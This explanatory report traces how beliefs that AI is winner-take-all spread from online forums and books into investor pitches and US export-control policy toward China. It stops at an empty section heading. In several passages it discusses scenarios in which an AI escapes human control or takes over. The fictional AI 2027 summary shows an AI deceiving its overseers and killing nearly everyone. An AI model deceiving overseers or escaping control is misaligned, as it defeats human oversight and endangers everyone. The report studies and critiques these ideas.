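# How beliefs about winner-take-all AI outcomes spread among investors, policymakers and the public

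## What do people mean when they say AI is winner-take-all?

A winner-take-all outcome in artificial intelligence (AI) is one in which the leader gets nearly all the power or profit and rivals cannot catch up. Many of the people who fund, regulate and build AI expect something like this. They often describe AI development as a race, usually between the United States and China. President Donald Trump has summarized the idea as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as an example of a race narrative that has taken hold in the United States.

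People who agree that AI is winner-take-all can mean quite different things. Some think one actor could end up ruling the world. Others expect one country to become richer and better armed than the rest, and an investor may only mean that one company will capture the market. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

### The basic terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people do. Definitions vary in how much they require. Rendall and colleagues define AGI as AI that at least matches the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. *Against racing to AGI*, published a year earlier by two of the same authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), required this on all cognitive tasks. Loose definitions are probably part of why a few researchers say AGI has already arrived while many others expect it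 within a decade. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual task, perhaps as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs, in Rendall and colleagues' comparison. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the term applies to newer systems as they overtake older ones.

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. *When AI builds itself*, by the AI developer Anthropic, describes the full form as systems "capable of fully building their own successors". A partial form is already under way. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic saw signs of AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%. An *intelligence explosion* is a very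 fast rise in AI capability, which recursive self-improvement might or might not cause. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could do a great deal of AI research without an explosion.

*Diffusion* is the spread of AI into everyday use across an economy or an army, which is different from inventing the best model. *Lag* is the time a follower needs to match what the leader can do today. *Export controls* are government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad. Developers need many of these chips to train frontier models, so a government can use the controls to try to lengthen a rival's lag.

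### Ruling the world, leading it, or owning the market

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim about world rule its standard name, *decisive strategic advantage*, which he defined as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". In *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that this is a demanding standard, since the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still could not impose the result it wanted. Iraq is a doubtful example because the invasion did remove Saddam Hussein, but being much stronger than an enemy is plainly not the same as controlling a country. Domination may also require more than the power to destroy. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*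 suggests that the dominant actor might have to be safe from every existing and future attack.

Bostrom's definition does not require the winner to be a country. Rendall and colleagues write that the winner could be a state, a non-state actor or, if people lose control of a superintelligence, the AI itself.

A national lead is a more modest kind of win. The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* uses the phrase "global dominance", but the benefits it lists are ordinary. The country with the largest AI ecosystem gets to set standards for everyone else and gains "broad economic and security benefits". Other countries would still exist, trade, arm themselves and perhaps catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore do not count the pursuit of a mere lead as racing to AGI. They argue that a race has a finish line, and that nobody talks of a race for gross domestic product. Transformer's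 *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, describing victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Winning in this sense means that other countries adopt American technology, which does not require anyone to build AGI.

The company version appears in investor pitches. In one pitch deck, Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the line as support for a view about world domination, but by itself the line is about competition between firms.

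Each claim can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a firm in a small neutral country builds the best AI and licenses it to every business and army that will pay. The firm takes nearly all the industry's profit, but its home country remains a minor power, and nobody dominates because each customer runs its own copies for its own ends. Katja Grace (2014) likewise observed in *Superintelligence 7*, her notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, that all the copies of one AI program could together outdo the rest of humanity without amounting to a decisive strategic advantage, since different parties would control them. She called this the usual outcome for new technology.

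Suppose instead that five American firms compete so hard that none earns much, while American factories and armed forces adopt AI faster than anyone else's. The United States pulls ahead in wealth and arms, but no company has captured the market, and China's nuclear weapons still deter an American attack. World domination without a leading country or a dominant company is a stranger scenario, but a coherent one. A laboratory that has never sold a product could lose control of its AI system, which then takes over, leaving no country in the lead and no market worth capturing.

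Some statements are hard to assign to one meaning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads on superintelligence "will have a decisive military advantage". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote the same year of "robust military superiority" for democracies. Mateusz treats both as other names for Bostrom's concept. That looks right for Aschenbrenner, who expects the leader to be able to destroy a rival's military power while suffering little harm itself. It seems hasty for Amodei, who wants democracies strong enough that autocracies cannot conquer or sabotage them. A country can be that strong without ruling anyone, although Amodei also hopes the lead might become a "durable advantage".

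### What has to be true for one actor to dominate

The domination claim is a chain of premises, and it fails if any one of them does.

1. There is a threshold that matters: some level of AI capability lets its holder do things that an opponent with weaker AI cannot counter.
2. One actor crosses that threshold well ahead of everyone else.
3. That actor can turn better AI into power, in the form of weapons, cyberattacks or industrial output, before the lead runs out.
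4. Rivals cannot copy the AI, steal it, or deter its owner from using it.

People who hold the view often picture the threshold as a single step. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to number the levels of AI capability and consider whether level 30 would give its owner control over someone at level 29, or perhaps only over someone at level 15. In the second case, the size of the lead matters much more than simply being first.

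Recursive self-improvement matters here because the faster AI progresses, the larger the gap in capability that a given head start produces. Bostrom observed, in Grace's summary, that leading technology projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If a follower is three months behind and capability doubles every year, the leader is about 19% more capable (2 to the power of one quarter). If capability doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable. Nobody can measure AI capability on so simple a scale, but the arithmetic explains why Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could decide everything, and why someone who doubts the intelligence explosion will usually doubt the decisive advantage too.

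A team that gains a lead in AI must still turn it into power. In a guest contribution to Grace's notes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought this conceivable but unlikely. His estimate dates from 2014, and a team with a larger budget would need a smaller increase. Budgets have since grown, and Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Transformer. Even so, a better drone design has no effect until someone manufactures the drones.

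Rivals will also try to stop the leader from staying ahead. They can train their own systems on the outputs of the leader's models, steal the models outright, sabotage data centers or threaten to bomb them. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the technology analyst Dan Wang, who notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either.

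Researchers dispute all four premises. For illustration, someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give all four together about a 24% chance. A firm believer in the intelligence explosion would put several of the individual chances much higher, because very fast progress would widen the lead and leave rivals less time to respond. For humans to win, the people who build a superintelligence must also be able to keep it under control, an assumption that Amadori and colleagues place at the center of the view.

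The chain also doesn't imply that a country should race. Mateusz distinguishes three claims: that AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage, that the United States can gain that advantage soon enough to justify the investment, and that trying is still its best option once China reacts. Many of the critics accept that domination is possible but think a race toward it is a terrible idea.

### How to tell whether a belief has spread

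Direct citation is the clearest evidence that a belief has moved from one group of people to another. Wang writes that Silicon Valley's views on AI made more sense to him after he learned the term "decisive strategic advantage", and he names Bostrom's book as its origin. The citation shows where he got the idea, though he rejects it. His letter also shows how an idea's meaning can change as it spreads. He defines the advantage as "a technology", whereas Bostrom wrote of a level of technological and other advantages.

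People also carry ideas from job to job. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom called the movement of staff and interns between AI companies an important way that ideas spread, and the same presumably holds for governments. Transformer reports that Jason Matheny researched existential risk at Bostrom's institute at Oxford, then joined a federal commission on AI and later the circle of officials behind the 2022 export controls on chips. A career like that is good evidence that someone met an idea and later had the chance to act on it, but not of what they believed when they acted.

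Shared funding is weaker evidence, because a funder's money can evidently reach people who disagree with one another. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid for work at two think tanks that helped shape the Biden administration's thinking on AI, and for a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It is also the primary funder of Transformer, which discloses this in the article that criticizes the race narrative.

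That leaves repeated wording, which researchers can study in bulk. An unusual phrase such as "decisive strategic advantage" is better evidence of spread than "win the race", which anyone might come up with. The results also depend on which texts are included. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) compares 14 texts by prominent technology executives and investors but leaves out Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, because neither had published anything that met the study's criteria. Researchers can also add interviews, as *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) does to map the debates in which narratives about AI emerge, change and fade. Its authors say the field studying AI discourse at scale is still relatively small.

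Even if all four traces are present, they would not prove that the belief caused a decision, because people with something to gain can use the same words. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. That argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, and a company facing regulation has reason to make it whatever it believes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) contends that officials and AI firms use national security language strategically to keep regulation light. Transformer allows for both true believers and speakers who want contracts, looser rules or investment returns, although one person can be both.

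Some critics say that talk of existential risk from AI leads technology executives to dominate policy discussions and push for self-regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that such behavior is common in for-profit markets, so the talk need not be its cause. It is similarly difficult to attribute effects to the winner-take-all belief, because a company or government might have done the same thing without it.

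American chip policy shows that talk of an AI race is weak evidence that the speaker believes AI is winner-take-all. Under President Joe Biden, officials worried about AGI invoked the race with China as a reason to restrict chip sales. The race remained official language under Trump, even though his adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed imminent AGI as "a distraction" and Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips. Better evidence would be a choice that went against the chooser's own interests, or a private record from before the decision in which someone gives the belief as the reason. The companies' public positions on export controls do not meet that standard. Either company may be sincere, but each position fits the company's commercial interests. Nvidia opposes strict controls and has chips to sell in China, while Anthropic supports them and competes with the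 Chinese developers who would buy the chips.

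## How did the idea grow in online forums and reach a wider readership?

The claim that one actor could win AI outright grew from an older claim about machines that improve themselves. The people who developed the older claim, mostly on blogs and forums, worried far more about what such a machine would do than about which country owned it. In 2024, a widely read essay series argued from much the same premises that the United States should build superintelligence first.

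### Good's explosion had no rivals in it

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow.

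The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since it is easier to make people in the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, then for about double the cost they could probably build an ultraintelligent one. This answers Bowden, but it doesn't show that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, as Good claimed, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Critics still make this objection, and Rendall and colleagues count David Thorstad's 2025 paper "Against the singularity hypothesis" among the strongest statements of it.

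Good wrote urgently, but he treated mankind as a single party rather than as rivals in a race. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the famous passage usually drop two parts of the paper. One is the opening sentence, where Good says human survival depends on building the machine early. The other is his condition that the machine is the last invention people need to make only "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

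Good later became a pessimist because of competition between countries. In a biographical note he wrote in 1998, he suspected that "survival" should have read "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing a machine takeover. "He thinks we are lemmings," he wrote of himself. The note can't have influenced many people at the time, because nobody read it aloud at the award ceremony for which he wrote it, and Barrat got a copy from Good's former assistant only after Good had died.

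### The 2008 debate over a one-day lead

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who later founded the forum LessWrong, also wanted AI built quickly at first. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes an early text in which he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 but thought 2020 the most realistic date for a self-improving AI, so he believed AI had to arrive sooner. His reasoning already has the form of a racing argument, with a rival technology instead of a rival country.

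By 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky was making a more cautious argument. He and the economist Robin Hanson spent several weeks debating on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, whether a single AI project could go "FOOM", meaning improve itself so fast that it outpaced the rest of the world.

In *Engelbart*, Yudkowsky discussed Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who had hoped to use better tools to build still better tools. Engelbart's ideas spread everywhere, but his group did not become dominant. Yudkowsky argued that a group's advantage compounds only through the work it does itself, and Engelbart still bought his chips and electricity from others and couldn't improve either. The same held for countries, none of which turned a lead in computing into control of the world.

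Yudkowsky then imagined technologies that would bring more of that work inside. The first was nanotechnology that can copy itself. If a hundred groups are competing and one succeeds a week early, its machines might spread across the Earth in days. He raised good objections to his own story. Self-copying factories aren't weapons, so somebody would still have to design those. Self-copying also comes in degrees. By the time one country has machines that build 100% of themselves, others may have machines that build 90%, and they will still have their nuclear missiles.

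Yudkowsky thought the danger was greater with "uploads", or computer emulations of human researchers, because uploads can do research on uploads. If one team got them working a day before anyone else, on hardware that ran them at 10,000 times human speed, the uploads would get more than a year of working time in an hour. If they used that time to become ten times faster, they would get more than a decade in the next hour. By the end of the day, the team would be far more than a day's progress ahead. Yudkowsky did not expect this future, because he thought someone would build an unsafe AI first, "followed in short order by the end of the world". He used it to argue that races become less stable as more of the research process feeds back into itself.

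Hanson replied in a post called "Total Tech Wars" that any new technology makes some people richer than others, so anyone can describe any technology as a war. If a large enough group believes the other side wants total victory, refusing to cooperate becomes sensible for everyone, and the belief becomes self-fulfilling. Governments have also wasted a lot of money on technology races, partly because they overestimate the advantage of being first. Hanson granted that a group which made the last key breakthrough in emulation at the right moment could become enormously rich. But he asked why it would conquer anyone, when most firms that get rich simply pay their shareholders.

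Yudkowsky replied that the outcome depends on how steep the path of discovery is. On a gentle path, nobody pulls far ahead, even if everyone keeps secrets. On a steeper path, a leader pulls away if it keeps its results secret but not if it shares them. On a path with cliffs, somebody eventually makes a discovery that would let them take over the world, even if everyone has shared their results until then. Hanson's self-fulfilling war can happen only in the middle case. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology probably belonged there and AI belonged with the cliffs. Hanson said he had yet to see the argument for that, and he was right that Yudkowsky had so far mostly described the cliff case rather than argued that it applied to AI. The three cases are still useful for classifying later writers, many of whom disagree mainly about which one applies.

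Yudkowsky feared an AI indifferent to people, rather than a single winner as such. He expected such an AI to take over the universe instead of trading, for the same reason that anyone prefers a payoff of 1,000 to a payoff of 10. He found a world without any central authority "obviously abhorrent", because its inhabitants would waste their resources on defense and nobody could stop a sadist from torturing captive minds. He was willing to consider a world order under majority vote. Either way, he thought the priority was to learn to build a safe AI before anyone built an unsafe one, and that an American AI nobody could control would be no better than a Russian one.

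One later forum discussion, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, includes the remark that computing power has turned out to matter far more than Yudkowsky's models implied. The 2008 debate was about what Yudkowsky called "a brain in a box in a basement". If progress instead takes enormous data centers, the candidates for making a sudden leap in capability are large companies and states, though this doesn't settle whether such a leap is possible.

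### Bostrom's book and the case for gradual progress

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument from blogs to a wider readership. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter within weeks. Bostrom thought the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence was more likely to take between minutes and a few years than decades. With rival projects months or years apart, the first could complete the transition before the second began it, and would then probably gain a decisive strategic advantage unless the projects had already joined forces.

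According to *Superintelligence 28*, a later installment of Grace's reading-group notes, Bostrom wanted collaboration on AI to begin early, while nobody yet knew who stood to gain most. He proposed a "common good principle" under which superintelligence should be developed "only for the benefit of all of humanity". In the same notes, the policy researcher Miles Brundage objects that many of these proposals assume AI will be easy to improve once it reaches a certain level.

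Hanson objected to the premise, arguing that intelligence is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which needs its own well-honed parts. He argued that a project that wanted to out-innovate the world would have to improve thousands of those parts faster than everyone else combined. *Superintelligence review*, on Brundage's website, quotes Hanson's summary that "there's no one place to improve it". Hanson imagined someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and involves iron, and pictures a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. He later complained, in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, that Bostrom's book "basically just assumes the scenario" and that hardly anyone was still debating how likely it was.

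When the debate resumed, Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because that is easier, and it will already be transforming the economy and the armed forces. He counted a takeoff as slow if the world economy completes a doubling within four years before it begins its first doubling within one year. Both rates are fast by ordinary standards. In a slow takeoff, whoever builds the best system would face rivals that are nearly as well equipped.

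In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander describes Yudkowsky's answer, which is that progress may look smooth afterwards on a well-chosen graph and still take everyone by surprise. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about it. A few years later, its IQ goes from 66 to 200 at the same rate.

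Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a project could gain a decisive lead even if AI progress were gradual, which many people had thought impossible. Five years earlier, he had posted comments in Grace's reading group on Bostrom's chapter. He thought a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world, since a single new warship could often beat a fleet of old ones. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, the required lead shrinks to between about four months and three years. Leads of that length are common in technology, and a project might keep one by using everyone else's published research while hiding its own.

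Christiano replied that a secretive project would run short of chips, energy and money. It would have to get them from an economy that was growing very fast, where competitors who sold their inventions would soon be able to outspend it.

A few months later Kokotajlo found a different mistake, which he said none of the commenters had caught. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a project has 100 secret ideas and its rivals find 100 a year, it is a year ahead. If the rivals speed up tenfold, the same 100 ideas put it about five weeks ahead. So acceleration shortens the lead a project needs, but it also shortens the lead the project has, unless the project produces most of the progress itself. Kokotajlo withdrew the argument, but he still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably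 get a decisive advantage.

Christiano doubted that a company could pull so far ahead, but he had meanwhile conceded that a major world power might, and that it could then win a war easily. This concession proved more important for the later debate.

Even so, neither of them recommended a national race. Kokotajlo wrote that a badly designed AI inside the leading project might take over the world, but he did not expect any human group to do so. If the leaders managed to make their AI safe, he hoped they would not use their advantage for conquest and would help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized projects.

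### "Situational Awareness" picks a side

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner reasons step by step from a trend in AI progress to the claim that the survival of democracy is at stake. The computing power used to train the best models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were adding a similar gain. By his comparison, this had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler in 2019 to that of a clever high school student in 2023. He argued that another jump of that size would make AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027.

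Companies could then run the equivalent of hundreds of millions of AI researchers, who might fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. That would produce superintelligence, which would lead to new weapons. Aschenbrenner pointed to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology destroyed a large Iraqi army with few losses of its own. If AI compresses decades of progress into years, a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could give a similarly one-sided military advantage.

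He also thought China could still win by stealing models from badly guarded American laboratories and building power plants faster. He warned that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never fall, and Transformer quotes his conclusion that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He argued that the United States therefore had to secure its laboratories and build trillion-dollar data centers at home, and he predicted that it would bring the work into a government project by 2027 or 2028.

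Most of this was familiar to anyone who had followed the forums. The idea of compressing a decade of progress into a year added a timetable to Good's intelligence explosion. But Aschenbrenner changed the role of safety in the argument. He agreed that people might lose control of superintelligence, and he gave the problem a chapter, but he treated it as a reason to be well ahead, since a country with a lead of two years, rather than two months, could use some of that time to be careful. He thought a treaty was unlikely to hold because either side could break out of it and win within months.

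Bostrom had used the prospect of a single winner to argue for collaboration before a race began. Aschenbrenner assumed the race had already begun, or would begin as soon as Beijing understood the stakes. His conclusion therefore depends as much on his view of China as on his view of AI, and the trend lines provide no evidence about China.

Mateusz says the race argument became prominent in 2024, mainly because of this essay and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Politicians, including members of the House Armed Services Committee in 2020, had already spoken of an AI race, but they usually didn't make clear whether they meant world domination or ordinary economic competition.

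### "AI 2027" and its reader in the White House

Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, published *AI 2027* with Alexander and three others in April 2025. It reached general readers as a story that follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over its research. Chinese spies steal one of the models, and a Chinese competitor stays only months behind. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest system is deceiving them, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using it.

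AI 2027 has two endings. In one, the committee presses on for fear of China, and the AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down, switches to a system it can monitor, and keeps control, though a handful of people end up with enormous power. AI 2027 says it isn't recommending the second ending either. It follows roughly the same timetable as Aschenbrenner and also predicts an intelligence explosion, but in its story the race leads the committee to ignore the warning, and the AI wins instead of either country.

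Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, in May 2025 that he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast earlier that month. Douthat asked Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if America paused and China did not, Americans might be at the mercy of Chinese AI.

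This is first-hand evidence that the scenario reached the White House. It also shows how little control authors have over what readers conclude. Vance gave fear of China as his reason for doubting a pause, even though that fear leads to disaster in the story he had read. He may well have held that view before he read it.

The evidence about *Situational Awareness* is weaker. Ivanka Trump recommended it on social media in September 2024, but she held no office. Transformer calls it widely read and reports that similar ideas became popular in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Some officials therefore probably met the ideas well before Aschenbrenner wrote them down.

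### Objections from inside the forums

Grace argued in *Time* in May 2023 that AI is less like an arms race than like a crowd on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. Everyone could reach it by walking carefully, but someone who sprints because a neighbor might sprint makes the ice more likely to break under them both. In a 2024 LessWrong post that Mateusz quotes, the physicist Max Tegmark distinguished an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", which both sides lose as soon as either one finishes.

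In *The Manhattan Trap*, which Mateusz summarizes, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue against racing to build superintelligence by using the assumptions behind the case for it. These are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. If so, a government that sees its rival about to finish has a powerful reason to attack first. An AI strong enough to defeat a great power is also strong enough to be catastrophic if it escapes control, and whoever does control it may no longer need to answer to voters. All of these dangers grow with the size of the military advantage.

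Mateusz asks what happens if the assumption about the prize is wrong. Two countries might race for a decisive advantage, fail to get it, and end up in something like the Cold War, with better weapons and more ways to start a war by accident. A country with a real but limited lead would be stronger but would still have to bargain, and writers who favor racing seldom explain how it would get its values to prevail.

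Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the claim that racing is at least in a country's own interest. They argue that people who believe this underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would keep, and neglect the alternatives. Aschenbrenner would answer that the alternatives depend on China, and that stopping alone means coming second. The critics reply that China may not be racing toward superintelligence at all, in which case an American crash program could push it to start.

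Hanson warned in 2008 that wars can begin because people expect them. Yudkowsky's reply still applies: if the path to superintelligence has a cliff, somebody will reach the edge whether or not anyone talks about a race, and milder language will not remove the danger. A critic who agrees with him about the cliff therefore needs an agreement that stops everyone, including whoever is in front, because American restraint alone would not be enough.

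## How did the idea enter United States policy?

American officials described AI as a contest with China seven years before *Situational Awareness* appeared. For most of that time, they meant that one country could become richer and better armed than the rest. Nearly all the main federal documents from 2021 to 2025 rest on this idea of a national lead. None of them openly predicts that one actor will rule the world, and only one, from November 2024, makes AGI the goal. The belief that AGI would be decisive may still have influenced some of the people behind these policies, but the evidence for that comes from careers, grants and later interviews.

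### China's 2017 plan and the American answer

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to that year. The defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. They wrote that the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" and that the contest was at least as consequential as the space race. Their claim was about national standing. China's target was evidence of ambition, but it didn't show that China would succeed or that whichever country led could stay ahead.

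Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence the following year. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and its members included Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Safra Catz of Oracle and Jason Matheny, the former Oxford researcher on existential risk. Its *Final Report*, published in 2021, said that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change.

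They came closest to a winner-take-all claim at the end of the executive summary, where they wrote that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages". The summary contains no evidence for this. "Build on themselves" might refer to a mild version of recursive self-improvement, or it might only mean that AI researchers use earlier results, as chemists also do.

Most of the evidence in the summary concerns American weaknesses. The government was short of technical staff and slow to buy software. Schmidt and Work added in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. The commission's spending requests included $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research by 2026. These weaknesses are good reasons to spend money, but they would be equally good reasons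 in an ordinary rivalry with no final winner.

Other parts of the commission's work suggest that AI would not produce a permanent winner. Schmidt and Work described AI as "often open-source, and diffusing rapidly", although they worried that only a few big companies and powerful states could afford the largest breakthroughs. The commission recommended talks with competitors about how AI affects stability in a crisis, and wanted Russia and China to promise that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons. A country that expected to dominate its rivals would have less need for such promises.

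### The October 2022 chip controls

The commission's proposals on chips had more effect than most of the others. A chip generation is one step in manufacturing technology and has historically taken about two years. American regulators had long tried to keep China's industry two generations behind, and according to The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, the commission wanted to make this formal policy. It also wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, where the key equipment makers are based, to adopt a policy of "presumptive denial" for applications to sell advanced chipmaking tools to China.

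Eighteen months later the Biden administration went further. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) abandoned the "sliding scale" under which the United States tried to stay a couple of generations ahead. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He was speaking to the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. Kevin Wolf, a former export control official, called the speech "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

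The change was large. Suppose the best chips double in performance every two years, with each new generation. A country that stays two generations behind always has chips a quarter as fast as the best. If foreign suppliers instead never sell it anything better than today's best chips, and it cannot improve on them alone, its chips will be a quarter as fast as the best after four years and one thirty-second as fast after ten.

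Sullivan did not justify seeking the largest possible lead by saying that AI is winner-take-all, though the goal is compatible with that belief. He listed AI as one of several computing technologies, alongside microelectronics and quantum systems, and gave biotechnology and clean energy the same importance. He also pointed to Russia, where sanctions after the invasion of Ukraine had forced the country to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. This suggested to him that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces.

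The Commerce Department issued the controls on October 7 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule required licenses to sell China advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and many items for supercomputers. It also covered some foreign-made products and Americans who help Chinese factories make advanced chips. The department would deny most applications for the chips by default, much as Schmidt's commission had proposed for chipmaking tools.

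The bureau's published reasons were that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and track its citizens. It cited an intelligence assessment that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade, and earlier findings that four Chinese organizations were involved with supercomputers believed to serve nuclear weapons work. The bureau did not mention AGI or a permanent lead in this explanation.

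The rule mentions China's 2017 target, though officials described it differently. According to the rule, China intends to become "the world leader in AI by 2030". *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release of the same day, quotes an assistant secretary who spoke of "a world leader", which a country can become without overtaking any other.

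Critics had begun objecting before the October rule, when news came out on September 1 that the government was blocking Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* sets out their argument that the controls would give Chinese chip designers the customers they lacked. Those designers could not win customers because Nvidia's products were better, and could not improve their own products because they had too few customers. The same argument returned under Trump, with much more support inside the government.

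### The people and the money

According to Transformer, *WIRED* traced the main work on the controls to several people whose careers overlapped at the White House science office and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Matheny was CSET's first director and later headed the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra later advised the White House on technology.

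CSET's publications support part of this account. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, published before the controls, discusses the security benefits of China's dependence on foreign chips. It then sets out options for controlling "chokepoints" in chipmaking equipment, beginning with lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. People who had worked at CSET later held office when the government adopted similar measures. This is good evidence about where the policy came from, but the proposals concern chips and do not depend on a belief in decisive AGI.

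Open Philanthropy, a foundation that focuses on global catastrophic risk, funded the think tanks CSET and RAND, as well as a fellowship for AI specialists in government. It had earlier given OpenAI $30 million, and its former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025.

Transformer concludes that the Biden administration's containment of China was partly driven by the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. This is harder to argue for the October 2022 controls, because Transformer also says that key officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after ChatGPT was released, which was nearly two months after the controls. Matheny, given his background, could have been thinking about AGI for years. But Sullivan and his colleagues also had to agree, and they had military reasons that would have been enough. When Brookings (2022) asked Chhabra to explain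 the administration's approach a week before the controls, he began with the pillars of Sullivan's speech, starting with investment in American science.

The evidence doesn't include a record from before October 2022 in which an official gives AGI as the reason for the controls. Open Philanthropy's funding can't establish that motive, because the organization also funds criticism of the race narrative. The evidence also doesn't show what would have happened without these people. The United States was already holding back China's chip industry before CSET existed, and other advisers might have tightened the restrictions after watching the sanctions on Russia.

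The case is stronger for the later Biden years, when talk of imminent AGI had become common in Washington. The vocabulary changed in Schmidt's circle, for example. The executive summary of his commission's 2021 report does not mention AGI, but the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Vision for Competitiveness* (2023) has sections called "The Road to AGI" and "What Does Winning Look Like?"

In January 2025 Axios reported that Biden's senior team had raised China in every background conversation with its reporters. It described every move as an effort to stop China from "beating us to the AI punch". The officials spoke anonymously as they left office, and may have made a messy policy sound more deliberate than it was. Even so, they clearly thought of AI as a race with China. The administration had tightened the chip export rules in October 2023, and in January 2025 it announced a licensing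 system covering most of the world. AGI is more likely to have been a motive for these later rules than for the original ones.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

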